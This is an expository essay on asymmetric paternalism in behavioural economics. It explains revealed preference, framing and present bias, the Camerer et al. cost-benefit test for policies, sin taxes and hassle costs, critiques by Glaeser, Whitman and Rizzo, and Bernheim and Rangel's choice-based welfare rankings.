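# Asymmetric paternalism: helping people who choose by mistake at little cost to those who choose deliberately

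## Why choices are not always a guide to welfare

Asymmetric paternalism is an approach to policy that aims to help people who choose by mistake while placing little or no burden on people who choose deliberately. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues made the case for it under that name in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). "Paternalism" in this literature means interfering with people, or steering them, for their own good. Motorcycle helmet laws are a familiar example, and they bind even riders who have weighed the risk and prefer to ride without a helmet. An employer who enrols new staff in a pension plan but lets anyone leave by filling in a form is less restrictive. Employees who would have forgotten to enrol get a pension, and those who don't want one can opt out in a few minutes.

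All of this presupposes that people sometimes choose against their own interests. Economists have traditionally assumed, for most purposes, that they do not.

### Reading welfare from choice

Economists' standard method for judging whether a policy makes someone better off is to ask what she would choose. The economist Douglas Bernheim gives the example of a policy that leads a woman called Norma to eat a salad rather than a sandwich. If Norma would choose the salad when she could have either, the analyst counts her as better off with it. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it treats choices as revealing what people prefer and treats getting what one prefers as welfare. Bernheim traces it to three premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern our judgments, and our choices follow our preferences.

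The method replaces an argument about the good life with a factual question about what people choose, and it stops the analyst from judging Norma worse off because her tastes differ from the analyst's. But as Loewenstein and Haisley point out in *The Economist as Therapist*, it can't be used to find out whether people make mistakes, because it counts whatever a person voluntarily does as good for that person.

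The premise that choices are coherent is the first to fail. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norman orders lunch for a meeting a week away. He may pick the salad if he orders at 1 pm, when he has just eaten, and the sandwich if he orders at 4 pm, when he is hungry. The options for next week's lunch are the same in either case. The hour of ordering is a *frame*, a feature of the choice situation that changes what people choose but not how good the options are for them. In standard theory, choice depends only on the set of available options, X. Bernheim instead writes C(X, f) for the option a person selects from X under frame f. When C changes with f, the choices reveal two contradictory preferences, so nobody can follow the instruction "do what Norman would choose."

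Norman's choices would be consistent if he cared about when he orders as well as what he eats. The two orders would then be different decisions, and the timing would not be a frame. Bernheim replies that, on this reading, a colleague couldn't use Norman's orders to decide which lunch to get him, because a lunch ordered by a colleague would be a third kind of option. An analyst who wants to use choices as a guide to welfare has to assume that people mostly don't care about the circumstances of choosing for their own sake.

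### Four everyday cases

A *default* is what happens to people who do nothing. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that workers pay into out of their wages. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, describe a large company where 37% of recent hires took part when they had to sign up, and 86% when the company signed them up unless they objected. Another employer raised its default contribution from 3% of pay to 6%. About 15 to 24 months after joining, 28% of employees hired under the 3% default were contributing 3% and 24% were contributing 6%. Of those hired under the 6% default, 4% were contributing 3% and 49% were contributing 6%. Everyone in both groups could have picked either rate, so either many people in the first group saved too little, or many in the second saved too much,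 or many did not much mind which rate they had.

These effects occur within one plan in the early years of a job, and they later shrink. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) follows employees at nine firms and estimates that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. One reason is that workers who have to sign up for themselves gradually catch up, so at least some of their apparent preference for not saving was delay.

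*Present bias* is a common explanation for that sort of delay. It means giving extra weight to whatever happens now, over and above any steady discounting of the future. In a survey that Beshears and colleagues ran in 2001 at a large employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little, 24% planned to save more soon, and 3% did. The usual model values a stream of enjoyments u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on as

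u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where δ is the ordinary discount for each period of waiting and β, a number below 1, marks down everything that is not immediate. Take β = 0.7, set δ = 1, and suppose for simplicity that people enjoy money on the day they get it. Offered $100 today or $120 next week, such a person compares 100 with 0.7 × 120 = 84 and takes the $100. Move both payments a year into the future and the comparison is 70 against 84, so the same person prefers to wait for the $120. When the year has passed and the $100 is on the table, the preference flips back.

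Economists often treat the patient choice as the true one and β as an error. Bernheim objects that the formula does not support this, because it fits equally well a person who is happiest living in the moment and overthinks decisions about the future. He notes that people on their deathbeds are not known for wishing they had worked longer hours. He makes an exception for addiction, where there is separate evidence that drugs disrupt how the brain learns which cues predict reward, but he does not think the exception covers every case of impatience.

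*Hot states* are passing conditions, such as hunger, anger or excitement, in which people act on impulse. Norman at 4 pm is a mild case, and buying a car can be a more expensive one. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that the weather affects what people buy. According to *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012), a news report on an earlier version of the study, a 20-degree rise in temperature went with 8.5% more convertible sales after allowing for the season, and the share of four-wheel-drive vehicles rose by 6% in the two to three weeks after a snowstorm of about ten inches. Buyers will own the car for years, in all kinds of weather, so the weather around the time of purchase should matter very little.

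People also make mistakes through *inattention*, even when they are calm. For example, they sign up for a streaming service, stop watching, and keep paying. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment-card records to examine months in which a bank replaced a customer's card, for instance because the old one had expired. In those months a subscription lapses unless the customer renews it, and cancellations jumped at all ten services they studied. They estimate that the obstacles to cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue from a given group of subscribers.

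### Internalities, nudges and Pareto improvements

Economists have long accepted externalities as a reason for the state to interfere with voluntary choices. An externality is a cost that falls on other people and that the chooser ignores, such as smoke from a factory. An *internality* is a cost or benefit to oneself that one ignores when choosing. If a car is $1,500 cheaper than its rival but will use $2,500 more fuel, a buyer who chooses it without thinking about fuel ends up $1,000 worse off.

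Whether such costs are real can greatly affect a policy's estimated benefits. Sunstein (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism*, notes that most of the estimated benefit of American fuel-economy rules comes from drivers' own savings on fuel, and the rest from cleaner air and energy security. If buyers already take fuel into account and prefer the less efficient car, much of that benefit disappears. He concedes it can be hard to tell whether people are overlooking a feature of a product or don't care about it.

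One response to internalities is the *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that forbids nothing and barely changes prices. The idea comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* collects their standard examples: putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, enrolling workers in a pension by default, and painting lane lines closer together before a sharp bend so that drivers feel they are going faster and slow down. Their best argument is that somebody has to arrange the cafeteria and every arrangement favours some foods, so the manager may as well favour the healthy ones. The argument is weaker for nudges that nobody has to add, such as warnings and reminders.

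Ideally, a nudge would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Economists value such changes because they don't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. But identifying one requires knowing which outcome is better for each person affected, and the choices of somebody like Norman conflict. One possible solution is to call an option better only if the person never chooses the alternative when both are available.

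### The same act, mistaken or considered

A man who buys a convertible on the first warm Saturday of the year may have been swayed by the sunshine, or he may have wanted one for ten years, read every review, and been waiting for a free Saturday. The salesman can't tell from the purchase which is true. Similarly, someone who deletes a folder of old photographs may have confused it with another folder, or may have copied everything worth keeping the night before. In each example, the first possibility describes a *mistaken chooser*, whose choice in that situation goes against their own welfare, and the second a *deliberate chooser*, whose choice serves it. The same person can be both in different situations, and the careful car buyer may well be paying for a gym membership he forgot about.

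Even with large datasets, it can be hard to tell mistakes from deliberate choices. Einav and colleagues fit two models to their subscription data, one in which people don't notice they are still paying and another in which they notice but find cancelling too much bother. Failing to notice a payment is plainly a mistake, but accepting a small charge to avoid a tedious phone call might be sensible. The same problem arises with retirement savings. Choi and colleagues found that workers who leave an employer cash out 42% of their 401(k) balances, and they point to a model in which present bias drives such withdrawals. Yet Beshears and colleagues observe that somebody between jobs may badly need the cash. The 42% presumably includes withdrawals of both kinds, but nobody knows the proportions.

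Bernheim imagines that economists have found a rule that perfectly predicts what people choose. The rule scores every option on two scales, discards those below some threshold on the first, and predicts that people take whichever remaining option scores highest on the second. Norman says the first scale measures how good an option is and the second how eye-catching it is, so people choose the most eye-catching option that is good enough. Norma says the scales are the other way round, and that people choose their favourite among the options they notice. They predict the same purchases but differ about which purchase would have been best, and no further data on purchases could settle the disagreement.

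So calling a choice a mistake requires evidence beyond the choice itself. Bernheim defines mistakes without appealing to hidden "true preferences". A choice is mistaken if the chooser misunderstood the options, given the information available, and would otherwise have chosen differently. For example, Norma likes apples better than pears. She chooses a yellow box over a red one because she remembers the yellow box as holding bananas, but it holds pears and the red box holds apples. One can detect her mistake by asking what she thinks is in the yellow box. Some mistakes are clear without asking, as when American visitors to London look left and step in front of a bus.

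The definition is a good one, I think most readers will agree, for boxes and buses.

Testing whether people know the relevant facts is harder to apply to choices driven by hunger or impatience, because someone may have every fact right and still choose differently an hour later. It also works one person at a time, and a legislature cannot quiz every car buyer. Sceptics of paternalism add that outsiders are too quick to see errors. As Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* presents their view, people may really like brownies and fudge, and present bias may have nothing to do with it.

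### Soft and hard paternalism

Philosophers have an older way of separating acceptable from objectionable interference. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A bystander who cannot warn him (in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese) may hold him back by force to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know and still wants to cross, a *soft* paternalist lets him go, while a *hard* paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to keep holding him back.

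Joel Feinberg, who worked this out in most detail, held that whether others may interfere with a choice for the person's own good depends on how voluntary it is. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice falls short of fully voluntary if the person makes it under duress, on a factual mistake, in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, through faulty reasoning, or without much consideration. Few choices are free of all these defects, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be voluntary *enough*, and demanded more when the possible harm was larger or harder to undo. On this view, later regret does not count against a choice. If young people take up smoking understanding the risks and knowing that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't started, Feinberg's soft paternalist has no grounds for a ban. Arneson thinks this is too absolute, because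 the good at stake for the person can be enormous and the interference as slight as requiring a seat belt.

Sunstein ranks paternalistic policies from soft to hard by how much they burden the people whose choices they target. Prison is very hard paternalism, a small fine is much softer, and a reminder is softer still. Psychological burdens count too, so a sufficiently horrifying warning label is closer to the hard end. For those who want a sharp boundary, he suggests asking whether the policy attaches material burdens to a choice.

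Feinberg's and Sunstein's distinctions between soft and hard paternalism can classify the same act differently. For Feinberg, dragging a man off a broken bridge is soft if the man does not know it is broken, however roughly the bystander handles him. A five-cent charge on a fully considered purchase, levied for the buyer's own good, is hard for Feinberg but close to the softest paternalism on Sunstein's scale. Sunstein's test is easier to use because an official can estimate the burden a policy imposes without knowing what anyone is thinking, but that estimate alone does not show whether the people who bear the burden were making a mistake. Feinberg's test requires knowing whether they were, which an outsider usually cannot see.

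Most policies also affect both people who choose by mistake and people who choose deliberately. Grossmann (2026), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, notes that compulsory waiting periods delay impulsive people as well as those who decided weeks ago, so Feinberg's criterion does not clearly class them as soft paternalism. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, argues that the case for bans is stronger when all or most choosers err, that nudges often do better when choosers differ, and that leaving people alone makes sense when they are informed and unbiased. This is sound advice for an official who knows which of those situations holds, but often the official knows only that some of the people signing, cancelling, withdrawing or deleting are making a mistake and some are not. The official then needs a policy that can be justified without knowing who is mistaken.

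## The cost-benefit test for asymmetric paternalism

In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Colin Camerer, Samuel Issacharoff, George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin give a test that an official can apply without knowing which individuals are mistaken. Suppose that a share p of the people a policy affects are choosing by mistake, and that each of them gains B from it on average. The other 1 − p are choosing deliberately and lose C each. Running the policy costs I per person, and firms' profits change by ΔΠ per person. The policy is beneficial if

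pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

In the pure case, B is positive and C is zero, so people who err gain and people who choose deliberately lose nothing. Real policies only come close to this. When a company enrolls employees in its pension automatically, for example, even someone who knows she wants to opt out has to read the form.

Firms can lose too, and Camerer and his co-authors admit that this makes true Pareto improvements rare. Often the firm loses what the consumer gains. Suppose a yearly reminder saves each forgetful subscriber $200 that a streaming company would otherwise have kept, and that a subscriber who never watches costs the company nothing to serve. Then ΔΠ is −200p, which exactly cancels pB, and the policy fails the test by the cost of sending the reminders. Anyone who still favours the reminder must give more weight to the subscriber's money than to the company's, or point to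 an effect the test leaves out, such as the poor service that companies can get away with when customers don't keep track of what they pay for.

Camerer and his co-authors order the policies from least to most heavy-handed: defaults, disclosure, cooling-off periods, and outright limits on choice. They treat disclosure as almost no burden on people who already know the facts. They use "cooling-off periods" to mean both compulsory waits before acting and rights to cancel afterwards. C tends to rise along the list, and a policy with a higher C needs stronger evidence that people are making mistakes.

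### How many people have to be mistaken

Leaving profits aside, a little algebra turns the test into a question about p. Multiplying out gives pB − C + pC − I > 0, and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (C + I)/(B + C)

The right-hand side is the break-even share, the proportion of people who must be mistaken before the policy does more good than harm. Suppose the policy is worth $200 to a mistaken chooser, costs a deliberate one $2, and takes $1 per person to run. The break-even share is then 3/202, or about 1.5%. An official who believes that between 5% and 30% of people are mistaken can go ahead without narrowing the range, because the policy passes at both ends. A rough estimate of p is enough only while C is small. If C is $20 instead, the break-even share is 21/220, or about 9.5%. The policy then loses $10 per person if 5% are mistaken and gains $45 if 30% are, so the official has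 to find out which is nearer the truth.

It's easy to read too much into the 1.5%, because B is an average over everyone who chooses by mistake, including those the policy fails to help. Few interventions correct every mistake they target. Suppose that a warning screen stops one mistaken person in ten, that being stopped is worth $200 to that person, and that the screen is as much of a nuisance to mistaken people as to everyone else. B is then $20 minus C. The table compares the two situations, with I at $1 in both.

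| Cost to each deliberate chooser (C) | Break-even share if B is $200 | Break-even share if the policy corrects one mistake in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| $2 | 1.5% | 15% |
| $10 | 5.2% | 55% |
| $20 | 9.5% | the policy always fails |

So a policy's success rate can matter as much as its cost to deliberate choosers. At $20 in the last column, the warning would do more harm than good even if everyone were choosing by mistake.

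### Libertarian paternalism

While Camerer and his co-authors were writing, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler were developing a similar idea, libertarian paternalism. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) defends steering people towards what is good for them as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. A footnote says that such a policy "may or may not be asymmetric" in Camerer and his co-authors' sense. Sunstein and Thaler are mainly concerned with whether people can opt out, whereas the inequality depends on how much opting out costs.

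Sunstein and Thaler take that cost into account. They describe a continuum, with measures that people can escape at almost no cost at one end and large fines at the other, and they generally think escape should be easy. In *Libertarian Paternalism and the "Yeah, Whatever" Heuristic*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein called many of their proposals "one-click paternalism". But they treat ease of exit as a matter of degree, not as part of the definition of libertarian paternalism. They suggest, for instance, that an employer could enrol staff in a pension plan automatically and require anyone who wants to leave to wait first, and perhaps to see an adviser. The scheme counts as libertarian because employees can still leave. Whether it passes the cost-benefit test depends on how much the wait and the appointment burden people who had good reasons to leave, and on how many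 such people there are.

A policy can also be asymmetric without being libertarian. In a reply to Whitman's essay *The Rise of the New Paternalism*, Shane Frederick asks whether anyone would object to compulsory life jackets at a dangerous river if comfortable ones were available there at little cost. Swimmers could not opt out of this rule, but C would be close to zero. Korobkin (2009) points out in *Libertarian Welfarism* that Camerer and his co-authors do not rule out coercion in principle, whereas Sunstein and Thaler do.

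Glen Whitman, an economist critical of both approaches, thinks the continuum leaves out whether anyone imposes a cost. A ten-cent tax on a Twinkie burdens a snacker less than living twenty miles from the nearest shop, so on a scale of costs the tax is the more "libertarian" of the two, even though the state imposes it and nobody imposes the drive. His complaint also applies to the inequality, because C measures how much worse off a person is, regardless of who caused the loss. People who object to being steered by officials, even when it leaves them no worse off, have to make that objection separately.

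### Small taxes on people who choose well

O'Donoghue and Rabin had a second argument for expecting C to be small, which they worked out for taxes. *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (2005) considers things that are pleasant now and harmful later, such as potato chips. Suppose a bag costs $1 and does $2 worth of damage to the eater's health, for a full cost of $3. People should buy a bag whenever eating it is worth more than $3 to them, and people without self-control problems do. People with present bias multiply later costs by β. O'Donoghue and Rabin count the price as a later cost too, because the dollar would have bought something else later. If β is 0.9, people with present bias buy whenever a bag is worth more than $2.70 to them, so they mistakenly buy bags worth between $2.70 and $3.

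Now the government adds a tax of 10 cents a bag and shares out the revenue equally. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the values people place on a bag are spread evenly, with 1,000 self-controlled and 1,000 present-biased people in each one-dollar range.

Among the self-controlled, only the 100 people who value a bag at between $3.00 and $3.10 stop buying. Their loss is small, because a bag was barely worth its price to them. They lose 5 cents each on average, or $5 altogether.

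Present-biased people now buy only if a bag is worth more than 0.9 × $3.10, or $2.79, to them, so the 90 who value it at between $2.70 and $2.79 stop buying. Each had been buying a bag worth 21 to 30 cents less to them than it cost, so they gain about $23 in total by stopping.

If the government halves the tax to 5 cents, the loss to the self-controlled falls to $1.25, a quarter of what it was, because half as many people stop buying and each loses half as much. The gain to the present-biased only falls to about $12.50. In general, with a full cost K, a tax t and n people of each type per dollar,

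loss to the self-controlled = ½nt²

gain to the present-biased = nβt[(1 − β)K − ½βt]

The loss depends on t squared, which shrinks much faster than t as t approaches zero. Economists call such a cost second-order. The gain includes a term in t itself, so it is first-order. The break-even share therefore shrinks with the tax. In this example it is about 18% for a 10-cent tax, 9% for a 5-cent tax and less than 2% for a 1-cent tax. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, if everyone's welfare counts equally, some tax on potato chips is better than none however tastes and self-control problems are distributed. (Their model leaves out the cost of collecting it, which would rule out very small taxes.)

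The best tax rate is much more sensitive to p. With the prices above, it is 14.9% if half of the population has a β of 0.9, and 5.6% if a fifth does. A government that set a 15% tax because it assumed the share was half would do more harm than good if the share were actually a fifth. O'Donoghue and Rabin conjecture that even a tax of 20–30% on potato chips would do little harm to fully rational people, but they call this an open empirical question.

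The argument depends on the government returning the tax revenue, which cancels out the payments made by everyone who still buys chips. Present-biased people buy more chips, so on average they pay more in tax than they get back, while self-controlled people get back more than they pay. Self-controlled people can therefore gain, while the people the tax is meant to help may lose more money than they gain in health. In this example, both groups can gain on average if more than 10% of people are present-biased, although a self-controlled person who loves potato chips is still worse off. According to *Sin Taxes*, a research summary from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, a sin tax widens financial inequality unless the government redistributes the revenue progressively.

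O'Donoghue and Rabin also propose that the government set a high tax on chips and sell a licence, for as little as one cent, that exempts the holder from the tax in future. People deciding about next month's chips are not yet tempted by them. If they know what their tastes will be, only those who should be eating chips will buy the licence, so people who choose chips deliberately pay only a cent. The scheme works less well for people who leave their licence at home or never had the chance to buy one, because they face the full tax whatever their reasons for wanting chips. The more such people there are, the lower the tax should be.

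### Why the argument does not carry over to hassle

Many paternalistic policies take up people's time and patience instead of charging them money. Suppose buyers have to fill in a form for each bag instead of paying the 10-cent tax, and the form takes up time worth 10 cents to them. Suppose also that the most anyone would pay for a bag is $5, so that 2,000 self-controlled people were buying. As before, 100 of them stop and lose $5 between them. But the other 1,900 fill in the form, which uses up $190 worth of their time, and that time can't be returned to them as tax revenue could.

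Present-biased people fare no better. Because they have to fill in the form now, they don't discount the effort it takes, and 100 of them stop buying, ten more than under the tax. Those 100 gain a total of $25, while the remaining 2,200 fill in the form and lose a total of $220.

Both groups end up worse off, and a shorter form doesn't help. Halving the time the form takes roughly halves both the gain to people who stop and the loss to those who carry on, because both are now first-order. A small burden is therefore not necessarily worthwhile if everyone who proceeds bears it in full. Hassle may still be worthwhile when the mistakes are very large compared with the burden, as when ten minutes of paperwork saves someone's pension, but one has to show that with estimates of B, C and p.

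The same goes for unpleasant feelings. In *Paternalism and Psychology*, Glaeser (2006) discusses campaigns that make smoking or overeating seem frightening or shameful. He credits Loewenstein and O'Donoghue with the observation that these campaigns work much like a tax, because people who carry on enjoy it less. Unlike a tax, however, the campaigns raise no money, so even a perfectly chosen one can waste more than an ordinary sin tax would.

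### People who are only sometimes mistaken

The inequality treats mistaken and deliberate choosers as two fixed groups, but the same person can choose by mistake one day and deliberately the next. The algebra is the same if p is the share of decisions that are mistaken instead of the share of people. The policy may then be easier to justify, since the person who loses two minutes to a warning today is the one it helps next month. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly show that if people differ only because their appetite for chips varies from day to day, a tax that helps the average person in a group helps every member of it in the long run.

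That works only if people err at similar rates. Someone who almost never deletes the wrong file bears C every time but rarely gets B, so the policy still burdens careful people to benefit careless ones.

A harder problem is that people make different kinds of mistake, and a policy that corrects one can make another worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example that counts against their own licences. People tend to assume that they will go on feeling as they do now. Somebody who craves chips on the day the licences go on sale may overestimate how much she will want them later, and buy an exemption from a tax that would have done her good. An official who knew only about present bias would count her as a success, but her loss should be subtracted from B in the inequality.

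### Officials make mistakes too

If people are bad at choosing for themselves, they may be no better at choosing for others. Glaeser argues that they are worse, and that the gap widens the more error-prone people are. He gives three reasons. Consumers have more to gain than officials do from getting consumers' decisions right. Misleading a few officials is also cheaper than misleading millions of shoppers. Glaeser notes that candidates for Congress and the presidency raised just under $2 billion for the 2004 elections, while ten companies each had a larger advertising budget. And voters, who choose the officials, lose little by being wrong, since one vote almost never decides an election. In a 1998 poll, 63% of Americans thought that their government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare, the health insurance programme for the elderly.

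The spending figures are weaker evidence than the argument about incentives, as Glaeser partly concedes, because they show how much companies spend rather than how much it costs to change one more person's mind. He also accepts that governments can gather some information more cheaply than individuals can, and he counts the halving of American cigarette consumption per head after the surgeon general's warning in 1965 as a success for paternalism.

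Officials may also err by doing too little. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2007), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, model voters with self-control problems who set the tax on harmful goods by majority vote, and find that the tax is usually lower than the best one. Experts' own biases are another worry. Liscow and Markovits, in *Democratizing Behavioral Economics*, find economists unrepresentative of the public in background and political views, and would rather have informed samples of ordinary citizens judge what counts as a mistake. This would help with bias, though a panel of citizens has no more at stake in a stranger's pension than an official does.

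A low C is the best defence against Glaeser's objection. If officials introduce the $2 policy described above and nobody turns out to have been mistaken, they have wasted $3 per person, which is the most they can lose by misjudging p. But they can also be wrong about B, and a low C doesn't protect against that.

Bubb and Pildes (2014), in *How Behavioral Economics Trims Its Sails and Why*, believe that this happened with American pensions. They say that many people never use their right to opt out, which makes a default in effect a mandate for them, and that policymakers have set defaults carelessly because they trusted people to opt out. Most companies that enrolled workers automatically set the contribution at 3% of salary, and many workers who would have chosen to save more stayed at that rate. In NYU Law's *Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that behavioral economics' nudge approach makes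 ineffective policy*, Bubb calls the policy a "stunning failure" that reduced total saving. The later estimate by Choi and colleagues, that saving rose by 0.6% of income in the long run, suggests that he overstated the case. Still, a rise that small is disappointing for the approach's best-known success, and the workers held back by the 3% default would have done better without automatic enrollment.

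Bubb and Pildes conclude that economists should consider stronger measures. They argue that economists who insist on freedom of choice rule out mandates that might work better than nudges before anyone has compared the two. Sunstein summarises the charge as one of cowardice, in that the nudgers found that people make serious mistakes and then shrank from the obvious remedy. This is a good objection to libertarian paternalism, but it has less force against the inequality, which can be used to compare mandates and nudges on equal terms. Suppose a default gives mistaken choosers $50 each on average and costs deliberate ones $1, while a mandate gives $200 and costs $100. Ignoring running costs, the mandate is better if more than about 40% of people are mistaken. Preferring mild tools is a sensible rule of thumb when the share of mistaken people is unknown and probably low, but the comparison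 should still include the mandate.

### From mild measures to harsh ones

Whitman and his frequent co-author Mario Rizzo fear that gentle policies lead to severe ones, because people tend to favour whatever looks like the middle option and to tolerate small changes. Automatic enrolment with the option to leave is the moderate position today. Once every employer has it, it will look like the hands-off position, and enrolment without that option will become the new middle. Whitman gives the example of smoking, which governments banned first on aeroplanes, then in bars and restaurants, and in some cities almost everywhere. He argues that this risk should be counted among the costs of a paternalistic policy, though he does not claim that it rules out every such policy.

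Thaler replied that Whitman had no evidence of such a slope. He pointed out that smoking bans mostly protect other people, and that Americans repealed Prohibition once they had seen it in action. Jonathan Klick of the University of Pennsylvania answered that Prohibition better supported Whitman, since the temperance movement began by asking people to pledge voluntarily not to drink spirits. Frederick expected mild measures to reduce the pressure for bans. If a warning sign reduces drownings at a river, people will see less reason to ban swimming there. Each side had only a few historical cases, so nobody in the exchange could say how often mild measures lead to harsh ones.

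David Friedman, in *Rationality, Nudges and Slippery Slopes*, warns more specifically that an official who doesn't want people to opt out will be tempted to make it harder, first by requiring a form, then by requiring people to file it in the right office, and eventually by not mentioning that the form exists. People are still free to opt out at every stage, so someone who checks only whether an exit exists would not object until the last step, if then. Checking the inequality would reveal the problem earlier, because C rises each time, and a policy that was justified when 1.5% of people were mistaken may now need 10% or 30%. But this works only if somebody measures C again after each change, and the officials adding the obstacles have little reason to.

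### Which preference is the mistaken one?

Rizzo and Whitman (2009) argue in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* that officials would need to know what people really want, how far people's choices fall short of it, and what people are already doing about it themselves, and that officials cannot know these things. Someone who eats too many chips at parties may already have stopped keeping them at home, so a tax based on her behaviour at parties would overcorrect.

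When C is small, much of this ignorance is harmless, because an official needs only a rough idea of p. But B has to be positive, and no one can judge whether it is without first deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences to respect. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the patient preference as the true one, and Whitman, like Bernheim, objects to this. Thaler answers that he and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but that doesn't help when people judge differently at different times.

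Frederick once had salmonella poisoning, and while in pain he decided that he would endure 40 more days of it before preferring to die. After he recovered, he raised the number considerably, and he says he still does not know which answer was right. He adds that doubt about hard cases is no reason to doubt easy ones. If sniffing glue gives a brief thrill but permanently destroys a person's capacity for pleasure, we can judge it a bad choice without a theory of preferences.

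Potato chips are a harder case. Under the 10-cent tax, 90 present-biased people stopped buying them. These people gain about $23 in total if we go by their preferences the day before, but lose about $4 if we go by their preferences in the shop, because each gave up a bag that was worth slightly more to them than it cost.

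## Pareto tests that use only unambiguous choices

When a person's choices conflict, an analyst can try to work out which of them shows what the person really wants, or can draw conclusions only where the choices agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take the second approach. By their standard, the 90 people who stopped buying potato chips under the 10-cent tax are neither better nor worse off without them, because they would have turned the chips down the day before but bought them in the shop. Where people choose the same way in every frame, the analyst can say which option is better for them.

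### Building the ranking

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a menu X together with a frame f, which they call an ancillary condition. Norman's two lunch orders, at 1 pm and at 4 pm, have the same menu and different frames. The analyst then fixes a *welfare-relevant domain*, the set of choice situations she accepts as evidence of what is good for the person. It may contain every situation, or she may leave out some in which she thinks the person was confused. The choices that remain determine a ranking called the unambiguous choice relation, written P*:

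x P* y if, in every situation in the domain where x and y are both on the menu, the person does not choose y.

The person may sometimes choose a third option instead of x, as long as she never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose Dana would pay up to $40 for a lamp after being asked to write down a low number, and up to $60 after being asked to write down a high one. The numbers are irrelevant to the lamp, and the analyst has no reason to trust one frame more than the other. If the lamp costs $30, Dana buys it in both frames, so buying is unambiguously better for her. At $70 she buys it in neither, so keeping her money is unambiguously better. At $50 she buys it only after writing a high number, so P* does not rank the two options. The lamp is worth somewhere between $40 and $60 to her, and her choices give the analyst no reason to pick the midpoint over any other figure in that range.

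If the analyst later found good reason to ignore the low-number frame, the lamp would be worth $60 and buying it at $50 would be better. Removing situations from the domain can add comparisons to P* but never removes any, since fewer choices are left that could conflict with them.

### Why this ranking

A ranking with a cycle is useless for policy. If an apple were better than a pear, a pear better than a banana and a banana better than an apple, no fruit on the menu would be best, and an official could keep replacing each fruit with a better one forever. P* has no cycles. Suppose it had this one, and all three fruits were on one menu. The person couldn't choose the pear because the apple is there, the banana because the pear is there, or the apple because the banana is there. She would have to choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she chooses something from every menu in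 the domain.

The argument works only if the domain includes the menu of all three options, so Bernheim and Rangel assume that it includes every finite menu with at least one frame. An analyst who kept only choices from pairs of options could get a cycle.

P* can still leave two options unranked even when a third ranks between them. Someone might pick the apple over the pear, the pear over the banana, the banana over the apple, and the apple when offered all three. The apple then ranks above the pear and the pear above the banana, but the apple and the banana are unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

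Bernheim and Rangel also want a ranking that never overrules a choice, meaning that it never places another option on the menu above the one the person chose. A ranking that left every pair unranked would meet this requirement but be useless. They prove that P* ranks the most pairs of any ranking that meets it. If another ranking placed x above y where P* does not, it would overrule a choice, because in some situation in the domain the person chose y when x was available. Bernheim later proved that P* is the only ranking that has no cycles, respects unambiguous choices and never overrules a choice in the domain.

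P* also has a simpler description in some cases. Imagine that each frame brings out a different "self", so that Dana has a $40 self and a $60 self. If every frame can occur with every menu, and each self chooses consistently, then x P* y exactly when all the selves prefer x to y. If they all prefer x, none of them will ever take y when x is available. Conversely, if Dana never takes y when x is available, then each self must pick x when offered only those two. The analyst can therefore apply a Pareto test to the selves without assuming that Dana really has more than one. This doesn't work for present bias, because the frames there are times of choosing, and a person can't choose today what to eat yesterday, so not every frame can occur with every menu.

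### From one person to many

Bernheim and Rangel use each person's P* ranking to define a generalised Pareto optimum. In its weak form, this is an outcome for which no feasible alternative is unambiguously better for everyone. At least one always exists, because if a person would choose an outcome from everything feasible, no alternative is unambiguously better for that person. There are usually more of these optima than in standard theory, because a change doesn't count as an improvement when anyone's choices about it conflict.

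An outcome is Pareto optimal in the strict form if no alternative is unambiguously better for one person and at least as good for everyone else. An alternative is "at least as good" for a person if, whenever both are available and she is willing to choose the original outcome, she is also willing to choose the alternative. A policy passes the corresponding test if it gives someone an unambiguously better outcome than she would get without it, and gives everyone else one that is at least as good.

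A more lenient test would require only that nobody else be unambiguously worse off. A policy that helped one person would then pass whether it pushed Dana into buying a $50 lamp or out of buying one.

Suppose a website advertises the lamp for $25 and adds $25 for delivery on a later page. Dana reads that page. Omar skims it and orders the lamp thinking he will pay $25 in all. When he knows the full price, he never pays more than $30 for such a lamp. A new rule requires the site to show the full $50 price from the start, and Omar doesn't buy. He is at least $20 better off, and if Dana makes the same choice under both displays, she loses nothing.

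The rule makes the shop's owner worse off. If the lamp costs her $35 to supply and deliver, she loses $15 of profit. Unless someone compensates her, the rule is therefore a Pareto improvement only among customers. Omar could in principle pay her the $15 and still be better off.

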